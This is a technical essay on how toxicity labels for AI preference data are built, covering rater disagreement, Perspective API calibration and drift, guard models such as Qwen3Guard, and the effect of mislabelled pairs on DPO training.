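Datasets often reduce several answers to one label by majority vote. Let $p$ be the share of people who would call a given response toxic. A panel of three people chosen at random calls it toxic if at least two of them do, which happens with probability

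$$P = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 40%, the panel says "toxic" with probability $P = 35\%$. Two such panels disagree with probability $2P(1-P)$, which is 46%, so a second panel matches the first only slightly more often than a coin toss would. If $p$ is 5%, two panels disagree only about 1.4% of the time.

| Share who would call the response toxic | Panel of three says toxic | Two panels disagree | Panel's vote is split |
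|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 14% |
| 20% | 10% | 19% | 48% |
| 40% | 35% | 46% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The 40% response and the 5% response will usually both enter the dataset as "nontoxic", with no record of the difference between them. If the developer repeated the labelling, the 40% response could easily be labelled "toxic". The same text, judged by raters from the same population, might then be a chosen response in one version of the data and a rejected response in the next.

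Larger panels make majority labels more stable, but the labels still don't show how many raters disagreed. If 40% of raters consider a response toxic, a panel of 101 would label it toxic only about 2% of the time. The label would almost always be "nontoxic", even though about 40 panel members would have considered the response toxic.

Labeling every split vote "ambiguous" is unreliable with only three raters. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 responses, suppose 900 would each offend 5% of people and 100 would each offend 40%. On average, the raters would split on 128 of the first group and 72 of the second. Most of the responses labeled "ambiguous" would then be ones that nearly everyone accepts, and 28 of the 100 contested responses would get unanimous votes. Sending the split responses to ten more raters would distinguish most of them, since a response that offends 5% of people would typically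 get zero or one further toxic vote, and one that offends 40% would get about four.

### One answer or every reasonable answer

Counting votes treats each rater as having one answer. But a rater might think that "Congratulations, you've invented the brick" could reasonably be called either toxic or nontoxic, depending on who is talking, and would still have to pick one on a form with two options.

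Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compare this forced choice with letting raters tick every label they consider reasonable. They call the ticked labels a response set, which for a toxicity question can be toxic only, nontoxic only, or both.

Different response sets can produce the same forced choices, so the response sets can't be recovered from the choices alone. Suppose that in one population, 45% of people would tick only "toxic" and 55% only "nontoxic". In another, 30% would tick only "toxic", 40% only "nontoxic" and 30% both, and those who would tick both choose "toxic" half the time when forced to pick one. Both populations would choose "toxic" 45% of the time under forced choice, but 45% of people in the first consider "toxic" a reasonable label, compared with 60% in the second. A developer who wanted to remove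 any response that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic would therefore keep the response in the first case and remove it in the second.

The missing piece of information is how people resolve their own doubts. Guerdan and colleagues represent it with a number $\beta$, the probability that someone who chose "nontoxic" when forced would also have ticked "toxic" if allowed. The share who consider "toxic" reasonable is then

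$$q = p + \beta(1-p)$$

For the response that 40% of people call toxic, a $\beta$ of 0.3 gives a $q$ of 58%, so most people would accept "toxic" as a fair description even though the majority label is "nontoxic".

This matters when a developer picks a language model to replace human raters. The usual check compares each candidate judge's labels with the majority label from people and selects the judge that agrees most often. Suppose that people who would tick both "toxic" and "nontoxic" tend to choose "nontoxic" when they must pick one, and that one judge would also tick both but tends to choose "toxic". The check counts many of this judge's answers as errors, even though it would tick the same boxes as people. It counts no errors for a second judge that would tick only "nontoxic" for these responses.

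An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) tested five commercial models as toxicity judges on Civil Comments. The judge chosen by the usual check performed 34% worse than the one chosen by the paper's own method. The published version covers nine models and 11 rating tasks, and reports a loss of up to 31%. That figure is the worst case across tasks that include fluency and factual consistency, so it isn't an estimate for toxicity.

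A bigger reservation is that the people in these datasets had given only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate their response sets. They could ask the models for both forced choices and response sets, and they used the models' $\beta$ values to guide the range they simulated for people. On one task, judging the fluency of summaries, the models' values ran from 0.1 to 0.53. The experiments show that the usual check can fail badly if people resolve their doubts differently from the models, but not how often people do so when rating toxicity.

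Collecting some real response sets would help, and in the simulations about 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to recover most of the benefit. Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation is the simpler step of adding a "maybe" option and instructing raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Welbl's raters had a similar option and hardly used it, but the definition they received described text that could be toxic depending on context "but you are not sure". A rater who was sure that a text could go either way may not have thought that the option applied. A small test before labelling a whole dataset could show whether better wording would lead many more raters to use it.

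### Whose judgement a label records

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found that much of the disagreement among raters follows from what they believe. Adding raters would not average out this part of the disagreement as it would random noise. In the study, 641 people in the United States rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearwords but attacked nobody. The raters then answered questions about their politics and attitudes.

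The strongest associations were for the anti-Black posts, one of which asked why there is no white history month. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, found these posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). The scale therefore seems to account for about a quarter of the variation between raters (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Raters who thought hate speech does more harm found the posts more offensive (0.45), while raters who valued the freedom to offend found them less offensive (−0.39). Black raters gave slightly higher offensiveness ratings than white raters (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5).

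The pattern reversed for posts with swearing. Conservative raters and those with traditional values found these posts, including a complaint about painful mosquito bites, more offensive. The correlation with traditionalism was 0.25, so traditionalism explains only about 6% of the variation in ratings. A conservative rater may therefore be more lenient than a liberal one about prejudice and stricter about profanity. Shifting each rater's scores by a fixed amount wouldn't remove this difference.

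The evidence on African American English is weaker. In the first study, raters with higher racist-belief scores were slightly more likely to call the posts racist (a correlation of 0.09), and no belief predicted how offensive raters found them. Sap and colleagues then ran a second study resembling ordinary dataset labelling, with 571 posts and 173 raters. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters rated each post. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, but many of these posts could also contain swearwords or slurs, so dialect may not be the only cause. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white raters did not differ in how they rated the dialect in either study.

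A scorer trained on such labels may reflect some raters' views more than others'. In a small pilot, Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with raters' judgements of how racist the posts were. The correlation was 0.29 for raters who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance and both correlations are weak, so the result is only a reason to investigate further.

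All these posts were written as if by people on social media, and raters disagreed partly about how to read the writer. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers chatbot replies and contains far more ratings of each than a majority vote requires. Raters judged the chatbot's final reply in conversations of up to five turns, in which people had tried to provoke it into an unsafe answer. In one set, 123 US raters each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings of each reply. A second set has 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from people in the United States and India.

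An estimate that 40% of people object to a reply has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 104 raters and 28 points with three. This is why the results from the small panels in the voting example varied so much.

Raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, with the options "yes", "no" and "unsure". Aroyo and colleagues counted a rater's overall verdict as unsafe if any answer was "yes", and as unsure if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure". About 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Although raters could answer "unsure" to every question, they mostly gave definite verdicts and disagreed with one another.

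The rule for combining answers probably exaggerates the unsafe share. If a careful rater had a 2% chance of mistakenly answering "yes" to each question, and the mistakes were independent, 28% of the harmless replies they rated would be labeled unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design or low-quality items.

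DICES also measures something wider than toxicity. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people's answers, includes a sample item from the larger DICES set. The user has said that they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they needn't talk to it if they don't want to. Raters must decide whether this is unsafe for any reason, from slurs to conspiracy theories. Some might find the reply a little cold, but you couldn't tell from a "yes" alone whether they objected to rudeness.

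The set of 350 also carries labels from Google's in-house safety specialists. One specialist labelled each conversation and five others verified the label. The specialists' label differed from the crowd's majority label for 34% of the conversations. The specialists said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in only 4%. The specialists write rating guidelines as their job, so they may have spotted policy violations that ordinary users missed or didn't mind. Majority voting could also have widened the gap. If 45 of the 104 raters agreed with the specialists that a reply was unsafe, the crowd's label would still be "safe".

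### Inferring a personal standard

If people's standards differ but are stable, a model could in principle adapt to each person. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond a Global Norm* with PRISM, a dataset of individual users' ratings of chatbot responses, from 0 to 100. Nobody had asked these users how much toxicity they would tolerate, so the researchers inferred it from the ratings and from Perspective's scores in six categories, such as insults and threats.

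For user $u$ and category $c$, the inferred sensitivity is

$$s_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_r d_{u,r}\,\tau_c(r)}{\sum_r d_{u,r}}$$

where $\tau_c(r)$ is the Perspective score of response $r$, and $d_{u,r}$ is the user's dislike of it, which is 1 minus the rating divided by 100. The result is an average toxicity score in which disliked responses count for more.

A user who sees two responses with insult scores of 0.6 and 0.1, and rates them 20 and 80, gets a sensitivity of 0.50. A user who rates the same responses 80 and 20 gets a lower sensitivity, 0.20, as expected. But a user who sees responses with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and rates both at 50, gets 0.60. This third user has shown no objection to insults, yet gets the highest sensitivity because the responses they saw were more insulting. Diaconescu and colleagues warn that the profiles may reflect exposure to toxic text or classifier bias as much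 as real sensitivity.

They used these profiles to steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open chat model, in seven ways that required no retraining. Some methods changed the prompt, some intervened while the model was generating text, and two generated several responses and picked one. They measured success by comparing the new response's six Perspective scores with those of the response the user had rated highest. All seven methods brought the scores closer, by 28% to 47% on average.

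Much of that improvement may have had little to do with the individual user. The most successful method put a safety instruction and a few examples, chosen for the user's most sensitive category, before the prompt. Diaconescu and colleagues checked whether each method reduced toxicity most in the categories where a user was unusually sensitive. This method's reductions matched users' own profiles about as well as they matched randomly assigned ones, so it had mainly made the model milder for everybody. Four of the other methods targeted individual profiles better but closed only 28% to 35% of the overall gap.

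The benefits also varied between groups. Rewriting users' prompts helped on average, but for mixed-race users it moved responses further from the preferred ones. The groups differed in size and the evaluation used only 200 prompts, so the ranking of methods within any one group is uncertain. Because Perspective supplied both the profiles and the measure of success, the study can't show whether users would have noticed or welcomed the change.

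### One label, a distribution or a personal standard

There is a strong practical case for a single label. A developer has to ship a model with some default behaviour, and a written rule lets raters, users and critics know what that behaviour is meant to be. Clearer rules would also remove the disagreements that come from vague instructions. But high agreement doesn't prove that a label is good, because raters who share a blind spot will agree with one another. Sap and colleagues point out that many hate speech datasets used detailed definitions, and that some recruited raters for their liberal views, yet other researchers still found bias against African American English in several of these datasets.

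Keeping the distribution of votes distinguishes a response that 40% of raters called toxic from one that 5% did. Sap and colleagues consider a majority vote inadequate and suggest modelling how labels vary with raters' identities or beliefs. The main objection to using the distribution is that it counts every vote, including those of people who don't mind racist text because they hold racist beliefs. It also depends on who was recruited, and 85% of the raters in Sap's first study were white. Someone must still decide what share of raters has to object before a response counts as toxic, and Guerdan and colleagues describe that cut-off as a policy decision.

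Collecting 104 ratings of every response would also be expensive. The GPT-2 dataset that Lee and colleagues built has 24,576 pairs, or 49,152 continuations. Three ratings of each would take about 147,000 judgements, and 104 of each would take more than five million. The work can also harm raters. When Welbl and colleagues surveyed theirs, 30% said at some point that the work harmed their well-being "much more" than similar tasks without toxic text, and another 32% said "a bit more". It makes more sense to keep every vote that a project already collects, and to collect extra ones only when the first few raters disagree about a response.

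Personalising a model is most attractive when people disagree about taste. Someone who dislikes swearing can have a model that doesn't swear without affecting anyone else. Personalising is much harder to defend for text that demeans a group, because the users who would accept such text are not the people it demeans. Diaconescu and colleagues warn that a permissive setting could weaken safeguards, and that a cautious one could suppress dialect, reclaimed language or replies that argue against abuse. They would allow personal settings only within wider safety limits.

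A developer could draw those limits with Perspective's separate scores for profanity and identity attacks, letting users adjust the limit on profanity while keeping the limit on identity attacks the same for everyone. Asking users directly how much swearing they want would be safer than inferring it from their ratings, because exposure can easily be counted as sensitivity in the PRISM formula. The brick joke would still be difficult to handle under any such scheme, since it contains no profanity and attacks no group, and the same user might enjoy it on one day and resent it on another.

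## What audits of automatic toxicity scorers and guard models show

Few developers can pay 104 people to rate every response, so most rely on a scorer or a guard model. Researchers have audited these tools by comparing them with human ratings and by scoring the same text again years later. Perspective has attracted most of the criticism, but its developer, Jigsaw, also published unusually detailed information about it. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the amount of criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse than tools nobody can inspect.

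### What a Perspective score means

According to Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub discussion, a toxicity score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. This fits how Jigsaw made its training labels. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) reports that between 3 and 10 raters judged each comment, and the label was the share who called it toxic.

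Welbl and colleagues treat the score as a calibrated probability that the text is toxic, so that, for example, 70% of texts scored at 0.7 are toxic. Gehman and colleagues read it the same way, because Jigsaw adjusts the raw output with isotonic regression, which maps raw scores to observed frequencies of toxicity using a curve that never decreases.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that Jigsaw's toxicity score doesn't correspond to how common toxicity is, how severe it is, or how far raters agree. Their main evidence is Jigsaw's technical documentation, which describes normalising the scores against a dataset that is half toxic and half nontoxic, a balance that hardly any real collection of text has.

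A score can be calibrated on a half-toxic dataset and badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose that a score $s$ is the correct probability on the half-toxic set, and that a developer uses it on responses of which a share $\pi$ is toxic. If the toxic and nontoxic texts are otherwise similar to those in Jigsaw's set, the correct probability $q$ for the new responses follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

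If half of the responses are toxic, the probability of toxicity $q$ equals the score $s$. A score of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 17% if 5% of the responses are toxic, and about 4% if 1% are. The same score therefore indicates a lower probability of toxicity when the response comes from a model that produces fewer toxic responses.

*Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) compared Perspective scores with human judgments of tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. Five trained raters judged each of 1,000 tweets, which were spread evenly over the range of Perspective scores. When Perspective scored a tweet at about 0.7, the probability that a majority of the raters called it toxic was about 0.2.

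The "8 out of 10 people" reading, which treats a score as the share of people who object, fails on these tweets too. The scores averaged about 0.5, so a typical rater should have flagged about 500 tweets, but the five raters flagged between 12 and 103. They had all worked on hateful content before and may have been harder to shock than ordinary readers, but that probably doesn't fully explain such a large gap.

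Vidgen and colleagues also calculated Perspective's Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, on held-out tweets. It was 0.25, the same as assigning every tweet a probability of 0.5. Recalibrating Perspective on the other tweets reduced the score to 0.06, though much of that improvement may have come from adjusting to the low share of toxic tweets.

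Perspective did much better at ranking the tweets. A randomly chosen toxic tweet had about a 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen nontoxic one. This is encouraging for methods that only rank responses, but much less so for those that depend on a threshold.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a similar pattern for comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with low Perspective scores far more dependable than high ones. It counts a comment as toxic if the median rater called it at least "moderately toxic". Of the comments scoring below 0.1, 2% were toxic, compared with 24% of those between 0.6 and 0.7 and 51% of those above 0.9. The study deliberately oversampled comments that divided raters, so Perspective would probably do better on a random sample.

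The best threshold also varied widely between people. For each participant, the same study found the threshold that best separated the comments they wanted removed from the rest. The median was 0.61, but for 21.6% of participants it was zero, which flags every comment.

### How the scores drifted

Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years without giving users version numbers, and it warned them that it couldn't announce every update. To test the effect, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The text hadn't changed since 2020, but the number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% reduction, although its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to nontoxic, and only 232 went the other way.

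Scores changed most for the most toxic text. In 2020, each quarter of the toxicity scale contained about 25,000 full sentences. After the rescoring, the top quarter contained 5,228 and the bottom quarter 48,600.

The new, lower scores may well have been more accurate, since the old ones seem to have been too high, at least for the election tweets. The rescoring can't settle this because it compares Perspective with an earlier version of itself, not with human ratings. It does show that a "toxic" label from 2020 doesn't mean the same thing as one from 2023.

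Drift can also change which model looks safer. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, scored each model's output when the model joined and did not rescore it later. The benchmark was less than six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% toxic to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd because many models had nearly the same score. The least toxic models mostly kept their places.

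UDDIA, a detoxification method published only a few months earlier, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% in its paper and 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it. Its developers had taken competing methods' results from an older paper, which used older scores. After Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods, UDDIA was more toxic relative to those competitors than its paper had reported. They recommend that researchers publish their models' output, record the date of scoring, and rescore earlier work before comparing against it.

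How much a scorer's errors damage preference pairs depends on the rules for building the pairs. Suppose Perspective gives the brick joke 0.48 and the insult to the baker 0.80. Under the rules that Arif and colleagues used, the chosen response must score no more than 0.5 and the margin is 0.3.

| Scorer version | Joke (chosen) | Insult (rejected) | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.32 | pair kept |
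| Both scores rise by 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.32 | dropped, joke above the limit |
| Insult falls by 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.29 | dropped, gap below the margin |
| Both scores fall by a third | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.21 | dropped, gap below the margin |

The last row is plausible, since the average score of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts fell by about a third, from 0.29 to 0.19. A recipe that used only the order of the scores would keep the pair in every row. But if a developer scored the two responses in different years, the one scored later might rank as milder only because Jigsaw had updated the model.

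Changing the threshold can matter as much as changing the scorer. In the election study, the candidate Ivan Lewis received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten that scored above 0.7.

### The text that Perspective misjudges

Perspective's errors follow patterns that a model can learn in training. This makes them more worrying than random errors, which would mostly add noise to the labels in a preference dataset.

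Some scoring errors come from what Perspective leaves out. It scores a short text without knowing who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. Hartmann and colleagues, citing earlier research, also report that it scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw's published documentation doesn't mention. The limit doesn't affect the 20-token continuations in RealToxicityPrompts, but 501 characters is only about 80 or 90 English words, and many chatbot replies are longer. A reply that starts with two polite paragraphs and ends with an insult could get a low toxicity score and become the chosen response.

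Without context, Perspective also tends to misclassify objections to abuse as abuse. VentureBeat, a technology news site, described an audit by researchers at Oxford and other institutions in which Perspective correctly classified between 15.6% and 18.4% of statements that denounced hate speech by quoting it or referring to it directly. The researchers wrote the test cases, so these figures don't predict an error rate for ordinary text. The errors still matter for recipes that ask a model to respond to toxic comments, because a response that quotes a comment to explain why it is cruel may score as more toxic than one that blandly agrees with it.

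Swearing also causes scoring errors. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* examines the 100 comments that Perspective overrated most compared with human raters. In 82 of them, the cause was profanity that the raters didn't mind. One, an enthusiastic compliment that began with a swearword, scored 0.83, though every rater called it "not at all toxic". Spacing also affected scores. Another swearword scored 0.93 with spaces around it and 0.21 when run together with the words on either side.

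Among the 100 comments whose toxicity Perspective underrated most, 39% were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. The researchers picked the worst disagreements in each direction, so this figure is a share of those errors, not an error rate. Still, if a developer paired a friendly reply that contains swearing with an attack on a minority that doesn't, Perspective could easily score the friendly reply as more toxic.

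Merely naming a group can raise a text's toxicity score. In slides about its early work, Jigsaw reports that a model trained without any correction for this gave 0.82 to an announcement of a gay and lesbian film festival and 0.46 to a dictionary-like definition of a Muslim. This happened because frequently attacked groups are named disproportionately often in toxic comments. Jigsaw added harmless sentences from Wikipedia to balance the data, so the released model should have done better.

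The problem persisted. Welbl and colleagues trained a model on web text after removing every document that Perspective scored above 0.05. When the model continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, 30.2% of the continuations that still scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A preference dataset with Perspective labels could therefore teach a model to avoid mentioning gay people. Hartmann and colleagues cite other audits in which Perspective wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs.

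The evidence on dialect is similar but harder to interpret. Welbl and colleagues prompted their ordinary model with tweets in African American English and tweets associated with white speakers. Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 72% of the African American English prompts and 59% of the others. Human raters who judged 100 continuations for each dialect found hardly any difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10. The first measure uses the worst of 25 continuations and the second an average, so they aren't equivalent, and a sample of 100 could miss a small difference. Even so, much of the gap in the automatic results may have come from the scorer.

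Thresholds don't transfer between languages either. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that Perspective gave German text higher scores than other languages, and that a platform using it would moderate four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Scores for Hindi can be too low. Hartmann and colleagues report an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A developer who applied one threshold to a multilingual dataset would reject harmless German responses and might choose abusive Hindi ones.

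Outsiders can measure these biases, but Jigsaw didn't document who its raters were, so outsiders can't tell whether Perspective over-flags a dialect because of the raters' beliefs, their instructions or the comments they were given. Hartmann and colleagues did find one mismatch between the instructions and the public definition. The definition requires a comment to be rude or disrespectful and also likely to drive people away, but raters could label a comment toxic for either reason alone.

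### What the closure leaves behind

After Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, developers will still be able to train on pairs it has already sorted, but they won't be able to use it to score new responses to the same prompts, extend the dataset by the same rule or check suspicious labels. The closure will affect RealToxicityPrompts more, because every new test with it requires new Perspective scores. Jigsaw isn't offering direct help with moving to another tool.

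Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts and Civil Comments. Between May and August 2026, they sent Perspective about 6.16 million texts and obtained 5.9 million sets of scores, each covering toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. Most of the texts that received no scores were in languages Perspective doesn't support. The archive contains record identifiers but not the texts, so users have to find the original datasets and match the scores to them.

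All these scores come from the 2026 versions of Perspective, so they can't show how an earlier version scored a response in 2020 or 2023. Perspective also gives no version number that researchers could use to tell when the model changed. If an old label conflicts with the archive, a developer won't know whether the label was a mistake or the scorer has changed since.

The archive is more useful for calibrating a replacement. A developer can run another scorer on the same text and find which score corresponds to 0.5 on Perspective. That would reproduce the old standard, including its biases, so Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparisons. For new evaluations, they prefer human labels where possible, or calibrated open models reported alongside them.

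The most used open alternative is Detoxify, which was trained on data from three of Jigsaw's public competitions. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between Detoxify's scores and Perspective's on English tweets. For OpenAI's moderation tool, the correlation was 0.72, based on its highest category score because it has no overall toxicity score. Even a correlation of 0.85 leaves about 28% of the variation in one score unexplained by the other (1 − 0.85²). Highly correlated scorers can also need different thresholds. If one scorer always gave half of another's score, the correlation would be perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 would label very different sets of responses toxic.

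Developers can avoid silent updates with Detoxify by keeping a copy of a particular version. But it is still biased, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent. It covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's tool is free but closed, and the company can change the model without changing its name, so a dataset that relied on it would face the same risks as one that relied on Perspective.

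### How the Qwen Team built a "controversial" label

Guard models with different policies can give very different results. The Qwen Team tested several on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in about 40 languages, and reported F1 scores. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the model flags, and its maximum is 100. On the English prompts, WildGuard scored 93.9 and Llama Guard 3 scored 50.0. Llama Guard's lower score would be expected if its policy still has no category for plain rudeness. WildGuard scored 17.3 on the Arabic prompts.

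Many of Qwen3Guard's "controversial" labels mark examples on which a strict and a loose model disagreed. The Qwen Team started with 1.19 million prompts and responses, some written by people and some by models. Several Qwen models voted on labels for the unlabelled examples, using a small hand-labelled set as a reference. After the strict and loose models had supplied the controversial labels, the team used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct labelling errors, which raised average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

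The strict and loose models were trained on different balances of safe and unsafe examples, but the Qwen Team contradicts itself about the effect of that balance. It first reports that doubling the number of safe examples made a model more permissive, which is expected because a classifier that sees more safe text will lean towards calling new text safe. A few lines later, it says that the strict model was trained with the extra safe examples and the loose model with the extra unsafe ones. The second statement is probably a slip. It doesn't affect which examples are labelled controversial, since that depends only on whether the two models disagree, but anyone who followed it literally would swap the two models.

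In an idealised case, changing the balance has the same effect as moving a threshold. Suppose that a model trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples gives a text a probability $p$ of being unsafe. Doubling the safe examples halves the odds, so the new model calls the text unsafe only if $p$ is above 2/3. Doubling the unsafe examples doubles the odds, and the model then calls it unsafe if $p$ is above 1/3. The two models conflict whenever

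$$\tfrac{1}{3} < p < \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The controversial label works much like the two-threshold rule for scorers, which treats scores between the thresholds as ambiguous. The Qwen Team tuned the balance on a validation set, so the actual controversial band may be wider or narrower.

### What strict and loose modes change

The Qwen Team argues that guard models with only two labels do not easily suit datasets with different standards. To test this, the team compared a two-label model with Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe, and in loose mode, which counts it as safe. The table gives F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter version.

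| Benchmark | Text classified | Two labels | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | prompts | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | prompts | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| ToxicChat | prompts | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| SafeRLHF | responses | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 |
| XSTest | responses | 93.7 | 91.6 | 93.7 |

Strict mode does best on Aegis because its annotators applied a strict policy. Loose mode does best on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, whose labels are more permissive. The choice of mode matters less when classifying responses, which is the task for preference data. Across the team's seven English response benchmarks, the largest gap between the modes is 6.8 points, on SafeRLHF. The gap on Aegis prompts is 15.6 points.

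The Qwen Team's published averages somewhat overstate the guard model's performance because they use the better of its strict and loose mode scores on each benchmark. The largest version averages 90.0 on English prompts this way, but 86.2 in strict mode alone and 86.3 in loose mode alone, both slightly below the 87.0 of a competitor, PolyGuard. Developers can choose the right mode only if they know how strict their labels should be. On English responses, using the better mode for each benchmark raises the average only slightly, from 83.6 in strict mode alone to 83.9.

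The RTP-LX results are more troubling for anyone who wants to use the middle label in detoxification. The largest Qwen3Guard model's F1 fell from 92.1 in strict mode to 74.8 in loose mode on the English prompts, and from 91.3 to 53.9 on the Japanese prompts. Loose mode treats controversial text as safe, which can lower F1 only if much of that text is unsafe by the benchmark's labels, so Qwen3Guard must have labelled many of these toxic prompts controversial. One possible reason is that an insult seems minor next to bomb-making instructions when a single policy covers both. A developer who discarded every controversial response as ambiguous might therefore discard ordinary, obvious abuse, which is needed for the rejected side of a preference pair.

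In Aegis, a safety dataset from NVIDIA, human raters could mark text "needs caution" when it was ambiguous or lacked the context for a decision. NVIDIA trained two guard models on the dataset, a defensive one that treats such text as unsafe and a permissive one that treats it as safe. Qwen3Guard's middle label can also be treated either way, but the Aegis label comes from human judgement rather than a conflict between classifiers. It shares a weakness with the "not sure" option in the study by Welbl and colleagues, because raters who hold firm and opposite views may never use it.

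### Whether models conflict where people disagree

The benchmark results are some evidence that Qwen3Guard's controversial label marks text that people disagree about. Different organisations wrote the policies behind Aegis and OpenAI Moderation, and Qwen3Guard matches both benchmarks better when controversial text counts as safe on one and unsafe on the other. This disagreement is between policies, though, and doesn't show that people applying the same policy would disagree about the same text. A two-label model with an adjustable threshold might have done just as well, but the Qwen Team's comparison doesn't include one.

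Vidgen and colleagues found that raters disagreed most about tweets that Perspective scored between roughly 0.5 and 0.8, and hardly at all about those with low scores. If guard models behave similarly, people should disagree more about text near the boundary than about text a model classifies as safe with high confidence. But the range of greatest disagreement isn't centred on 0.5, so a developer who treated scores from 0.3 to 0.7 as ambiguous would include many tweets that raters agreed were fine and miss some they disagreed about.

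Conflict between the strict and loose models may also be a poor match for disagreement among people. The two models share most of their training labels, many of which came from other Qwen models. If those models all wrongly labeled some kind of joke harmless, the strict and loose versions will probably both call it safe, even if people disagree sharply. The two versions can also conflict because of a quirk that no reader would share, like the sensitivity to the word "you" that Yue and Vance found in Claude Haiku. The same caution applies to conflicts between DivDetox's two judges, which measure different things.

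Hartmann and colleagues argue that any replacement for Perspective should give a score that reflects how much people agree rather than how confident the model is. An easy way to test Qwen3Guard would be to run it on the 350 DICES conversations, each of which has 104 usable ratings. If its "controversial" label tracks human disagreement, votes on the replies it marks controversial should be much closer to an even split than votes on those it marks safe or unsafe. The comparison would need to separate rudeness from the other harms that DICES raters considered, since people may agree that a reply is rude but disagree about whether it is unsafe.

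## What the mathematics says about ambiguous and mislabelled pairs

Raters disagree, toxicity scorers change over time, and guard models contradict each other, so a large set of preference pairs will contain some labels that are wrong and some that could reasonably have gone either way. *ROPO* (2024), which presents a training method for noisy preferences, cites studies that estimate 20% to 40% of preferences are incorrect or ambiguous. The DPO loss treats every chosen response as the better one, and some simple algebra shows what a model learns when that isn't true.

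### Where training settles when some labels are backwards

Take many pairs of the same kind, such as helpful advice paired with an insult. Let $m$ be $\beta$ times the difference between the two log ratios in the DPO loss, with the less toxic response $y_A$ first and the more toxic response $y_B$ second:

$$m = \beta\,[\log \rho(y_A) - \log \rho(y_B)]$$

This is the model's lead for the less toxic response. It is 0 at the start of training and grows as the model becomes more likely to give the advice and less likely to give the insult.

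A correct label gives a loss of $-\log\sigma(m)$. A backwards label swaps the two responses and gives $-\log\sigma(-m)$. If a fraction $e$ of the labels are backwards, the average loss is

$$L(m) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(m) - (1-e)$. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, at $\sigma(m) = 1-e$, which means

$$m = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

| Share of labels backwards ($e$) | Best lead ($m$) | Gap in log ratios at $\beta = 0.1$ | Growth in the odds of $y_A$ over $y_B$ |
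|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 22.0 | 3.5 billion times |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 1 million times |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 4,800 times |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 58 times |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | none |

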